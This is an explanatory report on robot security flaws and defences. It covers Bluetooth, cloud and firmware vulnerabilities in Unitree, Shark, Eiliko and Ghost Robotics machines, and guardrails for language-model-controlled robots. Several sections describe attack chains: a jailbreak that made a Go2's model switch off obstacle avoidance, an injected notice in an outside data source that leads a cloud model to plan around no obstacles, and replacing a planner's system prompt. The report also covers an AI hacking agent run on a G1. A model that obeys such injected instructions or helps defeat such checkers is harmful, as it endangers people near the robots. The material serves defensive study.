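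An owner's app sent the package to Unitree's cloud, which opened it and returned the key. The cloud required a login but did not check whether the user owned the robot, so anyone with a free Unitree account could stand near a G1, collect its package and have Unitree open it. Paganini quotes Laflamme's finding that this key unlocked both the robot's Bluetooth commands and the messages that set up its WebRTC control channel.

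With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings. The rest of the attack used faults in the firmware. A setup script copied text from those settings into a configuration file without sanitizing it, which let him force the robot onto a hotspot he controlled. The Bluetooth program also had a buffer overflow. It did not check that incoming data fitted in the fixed amount of memory set aside for it, so a long message overwrote adjacent memory. That memory helped determine which function the program called later, and Laflamme used it to run a command with root privileges.

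Operating systems make such attacks harder by loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses. Laflamme used a separate flaw, CVE-2026-76639, in the service behind the G1's chatbot to find the address he needed. This service accepts files of background knowledge but hardly checked their names. A sender could use a crafted name to store a file in another folder, where a second service would run it as root. The flaw gives an attacker root access without Bluetooth or a Unitree account, but the attacker must be able to reach the robot's internal network. The Bluetooth chain has its own number, CVE-2026-76640.

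All of these faults have routine fixes. The Bluetooth program should reject data that is too long, the setup script should treat settings as plain text, and the chatbot service should choose its own file names. VulnCheck rates the Bluetooth chain 7.7 out of 10, or high severity, and states in its advisory that the attacker needs no credentials. The robot itself requires none, but the chain as Laflamme demonstrated it required a Unitree login.

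Laflamme showed, with two robots in one room, that a compromised G1 could attack another. Each new target has its own key, however, and in his demonstration Unitree's cloud had to supply it. Preventing the cloud from supplying that key would stop the demonstrated attack from spreading.

Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May, and Unitree added an ownership check before the write-up appeared. The timeline that Paganini quotes dates the check to between 1 July and 6 August, while The Hacker News gives July. According to Laflamme, an attacker now needs either an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. That could still include a former employee with access to the company's account, or anyone who collected keys before the repair. A business that binds all its G1s to one account has particular reason to protect that login, since the cloud would presumably release the key of every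 robot bound to it.

It is less certain whether the firmware has been fixed. On 28 August The Hacker News could not verify any fixed version in Unitree's published guidance and had asked the company for one. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported on 4 December that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, four days after The Hacker News report, and that this version reportedly blocks the chain. Laflamme had not checked it himself. An update very probably exists, and owners should install it, but no independent test has shown that it repairs both flaws.

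### Shark's vacuums and Energize Lab's desktop robots

A robot also has to log in to the cloud, and many makers give it a digital certificate to do so. The cloud attaches permissions to each certificate. A vacuum cleaner needs permission to report its own status and receive its own orders, but SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuums, granted much broader permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and found that he could use it to command others in the same region of Amazon Web Services, the cloud platform that Shark uses. This is the same mistake as in Anna and Ben's example, with a machine's certificate in place of Ben's login. Any customer could have obtained such a certificate by buying a vacuum and taking it apart.

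James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reports that the commands ran with root privileges and that the vacuums stored Wi-Fi passwords unencrypted. On models with the necessary hardware, an attacker could also watch live video and retrieve a stored map of the home. The permissions let an outsider reach another vacuum, and he could then take complete control because the vacuums accepted root commands from the cloud. If SharkNinja had restricted those commands to a short list of maintenance tasks, the same certificate would have been much less useful.

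According to Modern Robotics & A.I., tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region in 24 hours, and about 674,000 of these gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He took control of one vacuum, the second of two he had bought for the purpose. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, wrote of millions of affected devices. That could be right across all regions, but tokay0's count covers only one, and seeing a serial number on the network does not prove that the vacuum would have accepted commands. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

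Weaknesses in Energize Lab's Eiliko, the desktop companion whose memory Azdoufal rewrote, exposed what people had told it. According to TechSpot's summary of an investigation by The Verge, he could read conversations from about 68,000 robots and more than 31,000 profiles of children. The service had also analysed the conversations to infer users' relationships and personality traits. One profile described a woman who felt isolated and had trouble trusting her family, which a fraudster could exploit. Azdoufal could search the whole database, and a search for "suicide" returned passages from users asking about death.

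The Verge tested whether this access still worked. A reporter, named as Sean Hollister in LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, during which it told him that his secrets were safe. Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes. Because the conversation was new, the transcript could not have come from an earlier one-time leak of stored data.

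TechSpot does not identify the exact check that failed. The service kept photographs of children and short recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. A missing ownership check, an exposed database or an administrator's login could explain how the rest of the data was exposed, and each would need a different repair. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

Azdoufal said that an attacker could alter every Eiliko at once. He altered only the reporter's robot, and could not have tested this without tampering with other people's. His claim is plausible if the function he used accepts any robot's identifier, but a limit on the number of requests or some other control might have interfered.

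| Robot | Seen by the researcher | Apparently open to attack | Taken over in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | 2 | Not counted; any within Bluetooth range on affected firmware, before the cloud repair | 2 |
| Shark vacuums | Over 1.5 million serial numbers in one region | About 674,000, judging by their replies | 1 |
| Eiliko | About 68,000 | Conversations from about 68,000; control of all of them claimed but not tested | 1 |

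The numbers in the last column are small more because the researchers held back than because the makers' defences stopped them, and an attacker willing to break the law would have no reason to stop at one robot.

### Why a cloud repair reaches every owner at once

SharkNinja fixed its flaw by correcting permissions in its cloud, without sending anything to customers' vacuums. Every command passed through that cloud, so unauthorised commands failed as soon as the permissions changed, including those sent with the certificate that tokay0 had already extracted. The fix also covered vacuums that were switched off or whose owners never install updates. Unitree's ownership check took effect in the same way for every G1 that relied on the key service.

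Each robot has its own copy of the firmware. The maker has to prepare an update for every affected model and test it carefully, because a faulty update can leave a robot unable to start. Each robot then has to be charged, switched on and connected, and often the owner has to approve the installation. A robot in storage stays vulnerable until someone updates it.

Different editions of a product may also receive different fixes. On the Go2, Unitree closed one route into the robot's internal message system in ordinary firmware, but Laflamme expects the flaw, CVE-2026-27509, to remain in the EDU edition because its buyers want to write their own control software, which is difficult without access to those messages. Adding an ownership check to a cloud service doesn't create this conflict, because no legitimate customer needs another owner's key.

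A maker that can repair every robot in an afternoon may still take months to start. James reports that tokay0 told SharkNinja about the flaw in March, and tokay0 recorded the repair on 20 July, three days after James's article. Mirchandani still described the flaw as unpatched that day. The confusion is understandable because owners and journalists can't look up a version number for a cloud service.

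DJI's case shows why someone should test such a repair from outside. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data, including the journalist's own review unit. DJI later said it had released two patches, on 8 and 10 February 2026. Azdoufal said that other flaws remained, including a way to bypass the PIN on the camera feed. Checking whether either of two test accounts could reach the other's robot would have revealed the original flaw before DJI announced its repair.

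A cloud repair also does not fix faults in the robot itself. The ownership check blocked the only demonstrated way for a stranger to get a G1's key, but the buffer overflow remained on every robot until its owner installed new firmware, and anyone who already had the key could still reach it. In such a case, the maker should close the cloud route first, because that change takes effect for every robot immediately, then send out the firmware and replace the robots' keys. It should also search its server logs for accounts that requested keys for robots they did not own, and warn the owners of those robots.

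## What an intruder can do inside the robot

An intruder who gets past the app, the radio or the cloud has broken into only the robot's outer software. Other programs inside the robot move its legs and read its cameras and microphones. On many robots, the intruder can use these programs without a second break-in, because they act on any correctly formatted message.

### How access to one program becomes control of motion

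Unitree's G1 humanoid runs more than 20 such programs, including ones for walking, the arms, speech, Bluetooth and updates. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, mapped its software and found over 40 streams of DDS messages, including microphone sound, camera video and laser scans of the surroundings. The messages are unencrypted, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report in a shorter paper on the same robot, so a device on the robot's local network can collect them just by listening.

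DDS is designed to connect programs automatically. Each program announces which kinds of message, or topics, it sends and wants to receive, and other programs on the network connect to it. A student can plug in a laptop and see the camera picture within seconds. An intruder can join the same way unless the developer has turned on DDS's protections. The intruder can then get pictures by reading the camera's topic, and may be able to control the legs by sending messages to a topic that the walking program reads.

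An intruder who can only send messages can use only the functions the receiving program provides. A walking program may apply its speed limit to every order, whoever sends it. With root access, the intruder can rewrite the walking program, including that limit. The worst internal flaws are therefore those that let an intruder gain root access with an unchecked message.

### CVE-2026-27509: from a network message to root access

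The Go2 robot dog had a flaw of this kind in the service that runs owners' block programs. Laflamme and Peng found it on 26 October 2025, two days after their robot arrived, and later reached the same service less directly, through the phone app.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, anyone on the robot's network could join its DDS traffic and send the service a message containing Python code. The service didn't check who had sent the message or whether they were allowed to install programs. It saved the code on the robot and linked it to a key combination on the handheld controller. Pressing those keys ran the code with root privileges. The link survived a restart, as in the later attack through the app.

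VulnCheck scored the flaw 8.5, or high. The key press is an obstacle because the attacker has to wait for someone to use that combination. An owner without the controller, which cost the researchers $400, would not set off the attack as published. MITRE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA from the day after disclosure. CISA recorded a working demonstration but no attacks, judged that an attacker could not automate the whole process, and rated the technical impact as total.

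The attack failed on ordinary firmware 1.1.11 because Unitree had already hidden the relevant topics. It still worked on the EDU edition of the same version, and Unitree's security team reproduced it in November 2025. Laflamme expects that edition to stay open but says this could change.

EDU buyers want much the same access as an intruder does. Robonomics' *The First Two Weeks of Working with the Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* describes a laboratory that bought a G1 and assigned at least five engineers to it. Within two weeks, they had set up remote login and were using their own scripts to make the robot walk and sit. If a maker closed the message system, software like theirs would stop working.

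Unitree could, however, keep the robot open to its owner without leaving it open to everyone on the network. With DDS's security features turned on, each program holds a certificate, and the others reject messages from any program without one. Unitree could ship the EDU edition this way and give the certificates to the buyer. This would be less convenient, since every new program would need a certificate and existing code might need changes. Unitree could also run user programs without root privileges, which most research on walking or vision doesn't need. Until Unitree makes these changes, a laboratory can give the robot a separate network that only its own team can join, although an infected laptop on that network could still send the message.

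### A second controller on the Vision 60

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, the US-made military robot dog whose administration page needed no login, has similar security gaps between the robot and its operator. On 27 July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). An attacker needs access to the robot's local network to exploit any of them.

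| Flaw | Missing protection | What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | A login for the control page | Watch the cameras, steer, manage the sensors and trigger the emergency stop | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-12990 | A check that each connected app is genuine | Join the operator's session unnoticed, watch the video and give some commands | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Proof that messages are authentic and unaltered | Disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control | 8.7 |

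An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-12990 connects to the robot with a modified app while the real operator is working. The operator stays connected and sees nothing wrong. The robot should accept commands from only one authenticated controller at a time and show the operator every device connected to it.

An attacker can use CVE-2026-12991 to lock the operator out of the robot. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) describes ARP spoofing, in which the attacker's computer poses as another device on the network so that traffic meant for that device passes through it. The attacker can then read, change or block messages in both directions. If each message carried cryptographic proof of its origin, the robot could reject forged and altered commands. The attacker could still block genuine ones, so the robot also needs to stop safely when it loses contact with its operator, and the operator needs a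 stop button that doesn't depend on the same Wi-Fi.

Getting onto the local network may not be hard. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory on earlier software, describes two ways in. Researchers recovered the robot's Wi-Fi and remote-login credentials from the control app, which stored them in encrypted form. The robot's internal router also gave a network address to any device plugged into one of its ports, so someone briefly alone with the robot could attach a small Wi-Fi access point and connect later from a distance. Anyone on the network could monitor all the robot's data, because it ran ROS 2 without authentication. The advisory's most severe flaw, rated 9.2 for severity, let an attacker imitate the operator's tablet and take full control, because the command link had neither encryption nor authentication.

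No fix for the July flaws had appeared publicly by early December 2026. INCIBE lists none, the NVD record shows no change since its publication, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported none on 4 December. Ghost Robotics may have sent updates to military customers without announcing them. INCIBE marks none of the flaws as exploited.

### What the G1 sent to outside servers

Mayoral-Vilches examined the G1's outgoing traffic as well as its internal messages. His company, Alias Robotics, sells robot security, and his papers conclude that humanoids need the kind of AI security software it makes. That is a reason to look closely at his conclusions, though he was not wholly critical of the robot and rated its security B+ overall.

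The G1 encrypts what it sends, so he recorded the data inside the robot just before encryption, for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. Within five seconds of starting, two programs had connected to outside servers. One reported the robot's condition, and the other handled updates. The robot's settings called for a report every 300 seconds, and each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long. It contained:

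- the charge, voltage and temperature of the battery
- the robot's orientation and the state of every joint
- a list of the programs running
- the use of processor, memory and storage

The captured reports contained no sound or pictures, although the papers' abstracts describe the robot as sending out data from many sensors, and the longer one names both. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede in the shorter paper that their limited inspection could not confirm this kind of surveillance. They inferred it from the robot's equipment, which includes microphones that record continuously with no light or sound to warn people, and software for streaming video to the cloud.

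The amount of data also argues against continuous recording. The two connections carried 187,378 and 27,301 bytes in ten minutes, which gives an average of

(187,378 + 27,301) × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,900 bits per second

A mobile phone call typically uses about four times as much, and video far more. Both papers also give rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, but at those rates the robot would have sent over 100 megabytes. The figures probably describe connection speeds during short bursts. The capture does not rule out that the robot sent recordings at other times, or over the chatbot's separate connection to a third server. The robot did not verify that server's certificate, so an attacker between the two might be able to listen in on conversations.

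According to Pandaily, Unitree also said in its public statement of 29 September 2025 that a connected robot sends only basic data, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. Most of the captured data fits that description, although a list of running programs and the position of every joint fit it less well.

The two sides disagree more about location and consent. Both of Mayoral-Vilches's papers place the servers in China, where the law can require companies to give the state access to data. They list the servers' IP addresses, but an IP address doesn't reliably show where a server is. The robot's settings contained one server name for China and another for everywhere else, which is consistent with Unitree's account but doesn't prove it. Unitree treats connecting the robot to the internet as the owner's authorisation, but an owner who connects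 it to get updates may not have agreed to let it send regular reports. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice, consent request or way to opt out, and argues that this breaks European privacy law.

Owners can't easily switch the reports off, because a supervising program restarts any service that stops and the settings files are encrypted. Blocking the servers with a firewall works, but it also blocks updates and other online features. The unencrypted messages inside the robot are at least as much of an eavesdropping concern as the reports, because a stranger on the local network could collect sound and video from them regardless of what Unitree's servers receive.

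### The robot as a base for attacks

Mayoral-Vilches also argues that an intruder could use the G1 to attack the network around it. The robot has an eight-core processor and eight gigabytes of memory, stays connected for long periods, and is already behind its owner's firewall.

To test the idea, his team installed Alias Robotics' AI hacking agent on a G1 and directed it at Unitree's cloud. The agent listed the robot's connections and found a private key that any program on the robot could read. Unitree's message server rejected its attempt to connect without credentials, and an attempt to reach the chatbot's server also failed. The agent then prepared a login with the robot's credentials, but for ethical reasons the team did not let the agent use it.

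The agent therefore mapped a target but did not break into it. The papers list possible results, such as sending false reports to the cloud or distributing malicious updates, but the team did none of these things. The longer paper also says the agent exploited connected systems and set up backdoors, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that nobody tampered with any system.

Even so, the basic argument is sound, because an intruder who controls any computer can use it to scan the devices around it. The main difference between a robot and an infected laptop is that few companies check robots for intruders. Unitree could limit the damage by storing the key in protected hardware and giving each robot's credentials only the permissions that robot needs. Owners can keep the robot on a network with no route to their office computers.

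### Motion, surveillance, deception and spread

Researchers have demonstrated each main consequence of an intrusion on real hardware, but usually in a milder form than the one people fear.

| Consequence | Shown on hardware | Only inferred | Hostile use on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Researchers steered robot dogs, humanoids and vacuums | Serious injury to a person | A vacuum chased a dog |
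| Surveillance | Researchers opened live video from robot vacuums | Covert sound or video from the G1 to its maker | Strangers used vacuums' cameras |
| Deception | An altered Eiliko lied to a reporter | Fraud or manipulation of a vulnerable person | Abuse through loudspeakers, but no known deception |
| Spread | Attacks passed from one humanoid to another | A worm in a large fleet, or a break-in to an office network | None known |

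In the clearest hostile cases, hackers hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuums in three US states in May 2024. According to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, one vacuum chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while strangers shouted abuse through its loudspeaker, and another in El Paso repeated racial slurs until its owners unplugged it. The owner of a third vacuum moved it to the garage because he worried that it could have filmed his children in the bathroom.

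OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) reports that Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. If so, the intruders logged in as the owners and didn't need to exploit a flaw in the robot. However, ABC journalists had already taken over a nearby Ecovacs vacuum over Bluetooth, so reused passwords were not the only way in.

The evidence of dangerous motion in legged robots comes from demonstrations. DARKNAVY made a hijacked humanoid punch a mannequin, and the Pennsylvania team got a Go2's language model to switch off obstacle avoidance. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the new database of robot weaknesses lists 81 of 255 robot records as capable of seriously affecting physical safety, though the group behind it stresses that this is its own judgement and not a count of proven attacks. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches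 cited a survey that found no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. There were few humanoids to attack at the time, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would fare in wide use.

Unitree's Go1, an older robot dog, may also have been used for hostile surveillance. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that two researchers found an apparent backdoor in the Go1 through which anyone could watch its owners. Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) summarises the company's explanation that hackers had illegally obtained the keys to a remote-access service and used them to control customers' robots and view their video. That would be criminal use, but the article doesn't identify the hackers or the customers, and Unitree may have been describing the researchers' own work. Unitree has discontinued the Go1 and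 says later models never used the service.

In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, barred imports of new foreign-made humanoids without waiting for proven cases, citing national security, as Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports. Unitree's main existing products remain authorised for sale, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026). The ban may reduce the risk that a foreign maker spies on American customers, but it doesn't stop intruders from exploiting robots already in use or fix missing logins on American machines such as the Vision 60.

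Deception is the least documented kind of attack, perhaps because it is hard to notice. People can tell that a vacuum shouting slurs has been hijacked, but they might not suspect a care robot that calmly gave a resident false advice. An attacker who can alter traffic to and from a Vision 60 might also be able to show its operator false information, though the advisory doesn't report any test of this.

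Each demonstration of spread, including UniBLEed, involved two robots close together. Spread to ordinary computers is a separate risk, because the attack on the G1's neighbour used Bluetooth and a flaw that office machines don't have.

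## Designing a robot so that one flaw does not give control

A single unchecked message gave an intruder root access to a Go2, and a missing ownership check made root access to a G1 possible. Makers won't find every such mistake before a robot goes on sale, but they can arrange its parts so that an attacker who gets past one meets another barrier. To decide where to put those barriers, designers need a map of the whole system.

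### Mapping the robot before building it

Threat modelling means mapping a system and searching the map for possible attacks while the design is still easy to change. Designers usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows the programs, stored data, people and outside services, with arrows for the data that passes between them. They then draw a line, called a trust boundary, around each group of parts under the same control. Where an arrow crosses a trust boundary, the receiving program is taking in untrusted data.

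At each crossing, the designers work through STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six threats. These are spoofing (forging an identity), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action that was not reliably recorded), information disclosure (leaking data), denial of service (blocking use of a system) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that a user or program should not have).

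In April 2026, Nagaraja and colleagues applied STRIDE to a ground robot whose planning software runs on a nearby server and whose language model runs in the cloud. They drew one boundary around the server and another around the robot, which gave six crossings. The table shows some of the threats they found.

| Crossing | Forge | Alter | Leak | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and server | Log in as the operator | Add hidden orders to a task | The robot's mission | Flood the server with requests |
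| Server and cloud model | Pose as the model's provider | Swap a safe plan for a harmful one | The system prompt | Cut the connection |
| Outside camera and server | Substitute a fake video source | Erase a real obstacle from the picture | The building's layout | Jam the feed |
| Outside services and the server or model | Pose as a map service | Put instructions into a reply | Mission details that the model sends out | Take the service offline |
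| Server and robot | Set up a rogue access point | Change or replay a command | The robot's position | Jam the radio link |
| Robot and surroundings | Put up a deceptive sign | Create phantom obstacles for the laser scanner | None listed | Blind the camera |

Repudiation appeared at every crossing because no part of the modelled system kept logs that would reveal tampering. After an accident, investigators would not be able to tell whether the operator, the model or an intruder had caused the movement. Cryptographically signed logs would fix this, though they would not prevent the accident.

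Nagaraja and colleagues also traced three attacks across several crossings. One of them begins at an outside service:

1. An attacker takes over a source of site information that the cloud model consults, and adds a notice that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in a certain area.
2. The robot's server sends the model an ordinary task.
3. The model looks up the site information from within its provider's own systems and receives the notice.
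4. The model accepts the notice and writes a plan that ignores obstacles.
5. The server turns the plan into commands, and the robot carries them out.

The user did nothing wrong, and every login and encrypted connection worked as intended. A filter on the user's words would have found nothing suspicious. The server has no record that the model consulted an outside source, so it can catch the attack only by checking the finished plan. A maker could close this route by performing all look-ups on its own server, which could then inspect and log the replies. Nagaraja and colleagues based the attack on published work against other software and did not try it on a robot.

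Their diagram covers only a single robot and leaves out Bluetooth setup, firmware updates and the cloud's ownership records. A maker of consumer robots has to add these, because many of the attacks on Unitree's products came through them. The diagram also changes with the robot's design. Running the language model on the robot removes the network links on which an attacker could alter prompts and plans, but it puts all the processing on one small computer.

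### Controls that any connected device needs

In their Go2 audit, Huang and colleagues recommend a separate key for each robot. That key belongs in a security chip, which can create it internally and offer no command for reading it out. Other programs can only send the chip a message and receive a result computed with the key. An intruder with root access could still use the chip to impersonate the robot, but could not copy the key to another machine or keep using it after the owner regained control.

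During pairing, the phone and the robot can use a secret from the robot's label to prove themselves to each other. Each sends the other a fresh random number, and the phone then returns

response = MAC(*K*, *r*₁, *r*₂)

where *K* is the secret, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two random numbers, and MAC is a function whose result only someone with *K* can compute. The robot sends a similar proof of its own, so that the phone doesn't hand the Wi-Fi password to an impostor. The two devices should also create a temporary encryption key through a fresh exchange that does not depend on *K* alone. Someone who later steals *K* then still can't decrypt a recording of the setup.

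This protects only what happens after the check. Anyone in radio range can reach the code that reads messages before it, so developers should keep that code short and test it especially hard. The maker's cloud needs to check separately, on every request, that the robot belongs to the account making the request.

Firmware needs a digital signature as well as encryption. Unitree encrypts its updates, but NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an attacker can obtain the key material and alter an update, and the robot will still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling in February 2026. Nobody had published a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the people in immediate danger were those who install firmware from unofficial sources.

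If a robot's updates are protected only by shared-key encryption, the key that the robot uses to decrypt them can also be used to make them. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the maker signs each update with a private key that is never stored in any robot. The robot checks the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures, so extracting it does not let an attacker forge updates. The robot should also refuse old signed versions with known flaws.

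These checks have to start when the robot is switched on. In secure boot, a small program fixed in the processor verifies the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after it. Huang and colleagues found no secure boot on the Go2, so its owner cannot verify what the robot is running. Laboratories can still install their own software on a robot with secure boot if the maker lets them register their own signing key.

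A service that nobody outside the robot needs should accept connections only from the robot's own programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a bridge on the G1 that passed messages from the local network into the internal DDS traffic without authentication. The robot also kept a fixed key in a file that every program could read. These two weaknesses helped turn the chatbot service's unsafe handling of file names into root access.

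Closing a service to other computers can be a very small change. In the Reachy Mini software that Akingbola and colleagues tested, the program that controls the hardware already accepted connections only from the PC it ran on, while the settings page also accepted them from other computers.

### Authenticated messages inside the robot

Closing the outer services does not help once an intruder is on the internal network. DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard, addresses this in three ways:

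- **Authentication:** each program presents a certificate signed by an authority that the maker or owner runs.
- **Access control:** a signed file lists the topics that each program may read or write.
- **Cryptography:** the software protects messages against alteration and, where the developer chooses, against reading.

SROS 2 is the set of ROS 2 tools that creates certificates, keys and permission files. On a robot that uses them, the camera program could publish pictures but not walking commands.

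The protection takes processing time, which matters most for large streams such as video and laser scans. Developers can reduce that time by setting the protection separately for each topic, for example by authenticating walking commands without encrypting them. Administration is often the greater burden, because certificates expire and a mistake in a permission file can stop two programs from communicating. In a laboratory that changes its software daily, someone will be tempted to turn the protection off entirely.

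DDS Security also has known weaknesses. In ROS 2's permissive mode, a program that can't find its keys starts anyway, without protection. Programs may exchange their permissions unencrypted while connecting, so an eavesdropper can learn which topics the robot uses. The keys are usually stored as ordinary files, so an intruder with root access can take them and impersonate any program on that computer.

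A certificate identifies only the sender of a command. If an attacker has tricked the language model, the planning program will send a harmful command with a valid certificate, and the walking program will accept it.

### Limiting what the model can ask for

Makers can prevent some harmful orders by limiting the information the model receives and the commands it can issue. They should keep passwords and access rules out of the system prompt and include only the functions the robot needs for its work. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot at the University of Western Australia whose model can only command it to move a certain distance, turn by a certain angle, or stop.

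A permitted function can still be called with a dangerous value, so ordinary code must check each call. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that the system they modelled does not check whether requested speeds and destinations are within safe limits, or whether the current task requires the function. For example, a robot sent to clean the kitchen does not need to open the front door. If a requested distance is out of range, the software should usually reject the call rather than shorten the movement, because later steps may assume that the robot has reached a particular place.

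If the model writes programs, something has to enforce the list of permitted functions. The safer method is to read the generated program as text, accept only calls on the list, and have a small interpreter carry them out. The interpreter can support loops and arithmetic while limiting how long they run. A developer could instead run the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access and few privileges. The sandbox protects the computer but does not check whether the robot's movements are safe for people nearby.

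### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A function list takes no account of the robot's surroundings. A plan checker compares the model's plan with them before the robot acts.

The Pennsylvania team behind the Go2 jailbreak built one called RoboGuard. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave it general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a description of the robot's functions. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives a map of the places and objects the robot has found. A language model that never sees the user's words turns the rules into precise constraints for that map. If a person is standing in region 2, for example, it might produce

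G(¬goto(region_2))

In this notation, called linear temporal logic, G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. Ordinary software then checks each step of the plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on simulated maps, with 210 trials for each attack. The RoboPAIR jailbreak produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its constraints and map. On a real Clearpath Jackal robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

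The paper includes a proof that the second stage always enforces the constraints. The proof does not cover whether the constraints are correct, and the failures came from incorrect ones. To produce the right constraints, the model had to recognise in some trials that a hammer can be a weapon. It also needed to reason step by step. Removing that reasoning in the office-building simulations raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

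RoboGuard raised no false alarms, but the evidence is thin. Ravichandran and colleagues used ten harmless tasks for each type of setting, and most involved looking for things or answering questions, such as counting chairs. A robot that carries boxes past people all day would give RoboGuard many more chances to be wrong. Each check takes one model query of about 4,330 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The researchers consider this light enough to run while the robot works, but they don't report the delay in seconds.

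Zhang and colleagues in Western Australia combined three simpler measures. They added a line to the system prompt warning that instructions may come from attackers, stored a record of earlier commands and their results, and wrote a distance rule in ordinary code. The robot may make a move of length *d* only if

*l*(*θ*) − |*d*| ≥ *s* for every direction *θ* from −*r* to *r*

where *l*(*θ*) is the distance that the laser scanner measures in direction *θ*, *s* is the safety margin, and *r* sets how far to each side the rule looks. If a wall is 1.5 metres away and the margin is 0.5 metres, a move of 0.8 metres passes and one of 1.2 metres fails. After a failure, the model may try again up to three times before the software ends the mission.

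Zhang and colleagues also asked the model, GPT-4o, to flag instructions that looked like attacks. In simulation, over 90% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 30% of openly harmful instructions and 32% of subtler ones that diverted the robot from its goal. Without this defence, a warning in the prompt, it had caught 25% of the openly harmful instructions and none of the subtler ones.

In simulation, the defence increased the response time from about 5.6 seconds to 6.6 seconds under open attacks and 7.1 seconds under subtle ones. On a real robot the increase was about 1%, and the researchers do not explain why it was so much smaller. They also treat every turn as safe, which may be reasonable for a compact wheeled robot but not for one holding a long object.

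*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that no single step in a robot's plan reveals. A robot might pour detergent into a glass, do several ordinary jobs, and then empty the glass into the coffee maker. *PROTEA* first cuts the description of the home down to what the plan involves. A language model then checks the plan one action at a time. After each action it accepts, a second model call updates a record of the home, so once the detergent is poured, the record would show it in the glass.

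To test this, the team took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they had designed by hand. They compared PROTEA with a single-pass check, in which the model receives the whole plan and every object in the home at once. The table gives results for three of the six models tested.

| Checking model | Harmful plans caught: single pass | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Correct alarms: single pass | Correct alarms: PROTEA |
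|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these models, PROTEA caught hardly any more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. The models flagged walking towards a bin, switching on a second light and throwing away clean towels. PROTEA did help the other three models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans in a single pass. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. All six models are now old, so a maker would have to repeat the comparison with a current one.

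The paper does not report delays, but the design requires about two model calls per action, so a safe plan of ten actions would need about 20, compared with one for the single-pass check. PROTEA can start the robot moving after approving the first action, but the robot may then have to stop halfway through a job.

False alarms matter more in a home than in these tests, because nearly every plan a home robot makes is harmless. Suppose a robot makes 100 harmless plans a day and its checker wrongly stops 5% of them. The owner would see five false alarms a day and perhaps never a real attack, and would soon look for a way to turn the checker off.

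### If the attacker can edit the rules

Akingbola and colleagues warn that a checker may also trust an attacker who replaces the system prompt, and they specifically mention RoboGuard.

RoboGuard is a good defence against the attack on the Reachy Mini because it keeps its rules in its own prompt, separate from that of the model that plans the robot's actions. An attacker who replaced the planning model's prompt would change the plans, but RoboGuard would still test them against the same rules. The same attack would remove the Western Australian defence's warning about attackers, which is a line in the planning model's prompt, but its distance rule is code and would keep working.

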